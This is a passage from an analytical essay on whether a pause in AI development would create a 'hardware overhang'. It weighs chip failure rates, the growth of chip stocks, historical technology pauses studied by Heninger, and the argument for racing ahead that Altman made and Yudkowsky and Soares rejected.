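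| Chip production | 0.82% fail a year | 9% fail a year | 30% a year, as in GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Stays at last year's level | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Keeps growing | 11.3 | 10.3 | 8.4 |

Even at GATE's rate, the stock of chips grows unless production falls sharply. At a 9% failure rate, deliveries would have to drop by about 85% before the stock began to shrink.

Not all of these chips could be used immediately, since Amazon already has racks waiting for electricity. The number in use would be limited by how many data centres companies kept building during the interruption. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and it expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If construction continued through a pause that began now, one company could end the pause with a site about two and a half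 times the size of today's largest.

Old chips may also fall behind faster than growth in computing power suggests. Li finds that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference may come from software that also helps old chips. But if much of it comes from the design of newer systems, a stock of H100s would quickly fall behind at work that makes up a growing share of training.

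If production stops, M is zero and the owner depends on what it already has. It would also have trouble rebuilding quickly afterwards. GATE includes a penalty for buying chips in a hurry. If x is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, its default settings make the price

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x

times the normal one. Adding 10% costs about a third more than usual, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. The second figure looks too high for a boom, because the world's stock has recently more than doubled in a year without anything like a tenfold rise in chip prices. It might be closer to the truth after a long halt, when suppliers would have lost staff and given their production lines to other customers. Old chips would then be worth more than P suggests, since their owner could use them while everyone else was waiting for new ones.

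### How big a jump could a pause store up?

In the overhang scenario that *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes, a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Chips improve in the meantime, so developers can immediately train with much more computing power than before, and capabilities rise very quickly until they are back on their old trend. The worry is that safety researchers would get less time with each new generation of models, and society less time to adjust. If that is what would happen, steady progress might be safer than a pause.

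The figures above suggest that if chip production keeps growing through a three-year interruption, the stock of chips ends up about 11.3 times as large. Developers who put the same share of it into a run of the same length could then train with 11.3 times as much computing power. Frontier runs have grown fivefold a year, so this jump equals about 18 months of normal growth. Developers would still be below the old trend, which would have produced a 125-fold increase over the three years. They could get closer to it by using a larger share of their chips for one run.

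If 9% of chips fail each year instead of 0.82%, the jump shrinks by about three weeks' worth of growth. At GATE's 30%, it shrinks by a little over two months' worth. Almost all of the computing power behind the jump would come from chips made after the pause began, so the decay of older chips would protect against an overhang less than some people expect.

Decay matters much more if chip production stops as well, because developers then resume with less hardware than they had. Better algorithms could still produce a jump in capabilities. In the high-loss case, 38% of the original chips are usable after three years. To offset that loss, researchers would have to cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.38 a year, which is below the range of 1.5 to 3 that seems reasonable for a large, fixed cluster. At a factor of 3 a year, the remaining chips could do the work of ten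 times the original stock. Developers would restart behind where they left off only if research had also stopped or nearly stopped.

### Has any other technology jumped after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the essay for AI Impacts, doubts that a jump would happen. He looked through 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies, several hundred graphs in total, for cases where steady growth paused because of an outside cause and then rapid growth returned it to the trend, as the overhang argument predicts. He found no good example.

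The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, and there was little more until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the pre-war trend, and stalled again. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft between 1939 and 1963, but private buyers could hardly get them until after 1958. The 1960s jump came from these new engines, not from any left over from 1939, so in the formula it came entirely from M.

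Other candidates fit less well. Optical fibre and particle accelerators had slow periods followed by fast ones, but the causes were technical problems with the technologies themselves. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that years of industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the falling cost trend of the 1960s to the present and expect a millionfold drop.

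Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave strict rules behind. For example, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a year later they replaced the ban with guidelines that still restricted research much more than before the halt. A ban also makes a field less exciting, so investors and talented people leave. It also reduces demand for the technology's main input, which for AI is chips.

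His search is less decisive than it sounds. An overhang requires an outside force to stop a technology while its main input keeps improving, which has seldom happened. One partial jump among a handful of such pauses is weak evidence of how likely a jump is. Another possible case is the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited warship building while aircraft kept improving. The US then commissioned more than two dozen fleet and light carriers during the Second World War. But the war would have caused a building boom with or without the treaties, so this case isn't a clean test either.

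Heninger's reasons are more useful than his count, and each affects a different term of the formula. If a ban lasts longer than planned, S has more time to fall. If 4% of chips fail each year, about two thirds would still work after ten years, though a constant rate may not hold for chips that old. If engineers leave, A falls because the owner has nobody who can run the chips as one cluster. If chip orders collapse, M falls, which would shrink the jump far more than the other two changes. Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but not the most likely result of a pause.

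### A pause on only the largest runs

Heninger's point about demand is weaker if governments restrict only the largest training runs, which is more likely than a ban on all AI research. If the other leading developers divide their computing power roughly as OpenAI does, the largest runs use less than 3% of the world's AI computing power, so restricting them would hardly reduce demand for chips. Researchers would also keep improving algorithms on smaller models.

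Companies that weren't among the leaders might even invest more during such a pause, because they could catch up while the leaders stood still. More companies would then be ready to start a large training run when the pause ended.

In this kind of pause, decay has almost no effect, because chips stay in use, owners replace the ones that fail, and the stock grows about as fast as it would have anyway. The jump would be close to the full 18 months of hardware growth, plus any gains from better algorithms.

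Only A might hold it back, because chips that are serving customers are not free for training. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If that continued, owners would have good reason to leave their chips in inference when the pause ended. But developers wouldn't need to take many chips back from customers. At last year's pace, the world's computing power grows by 3% in less than three weeks, so developers could train on newly delivered chips if they had a site where they could wire enough of them together.

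### Racing to avoid an overhang

Some people have used the same worry to argue for developing AI as fast as possible. They argue that if the smartest models always need most of the world's chips, nobody can suddenly run thousands of them, so change stays gradual. In 2023, Sam Altman gave this as a reason for OpenAI's speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website. They add that Altman undermined it by rushing to build far more computing hardware.

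One objection is that racing can also create an overhang. Training a model may take a huge cluster, all of which can run copies of the model once training ends. For instance, 100,000 H100s could hold about 6,250 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The loss of chip value over time does not prevent this kind of overhang, because the chips have had no time to age.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a model which at first needed a large part of the world's computing power might soon find algorithms that let it run on much less. If they are right, an old stock of chips could become more dangerous over time, even as some failed. At a 4% annual failure rate, a stock loses about 11% of its chips in three years. One improvement that halved the computing needed to run a model would outweigh that loss several times over.
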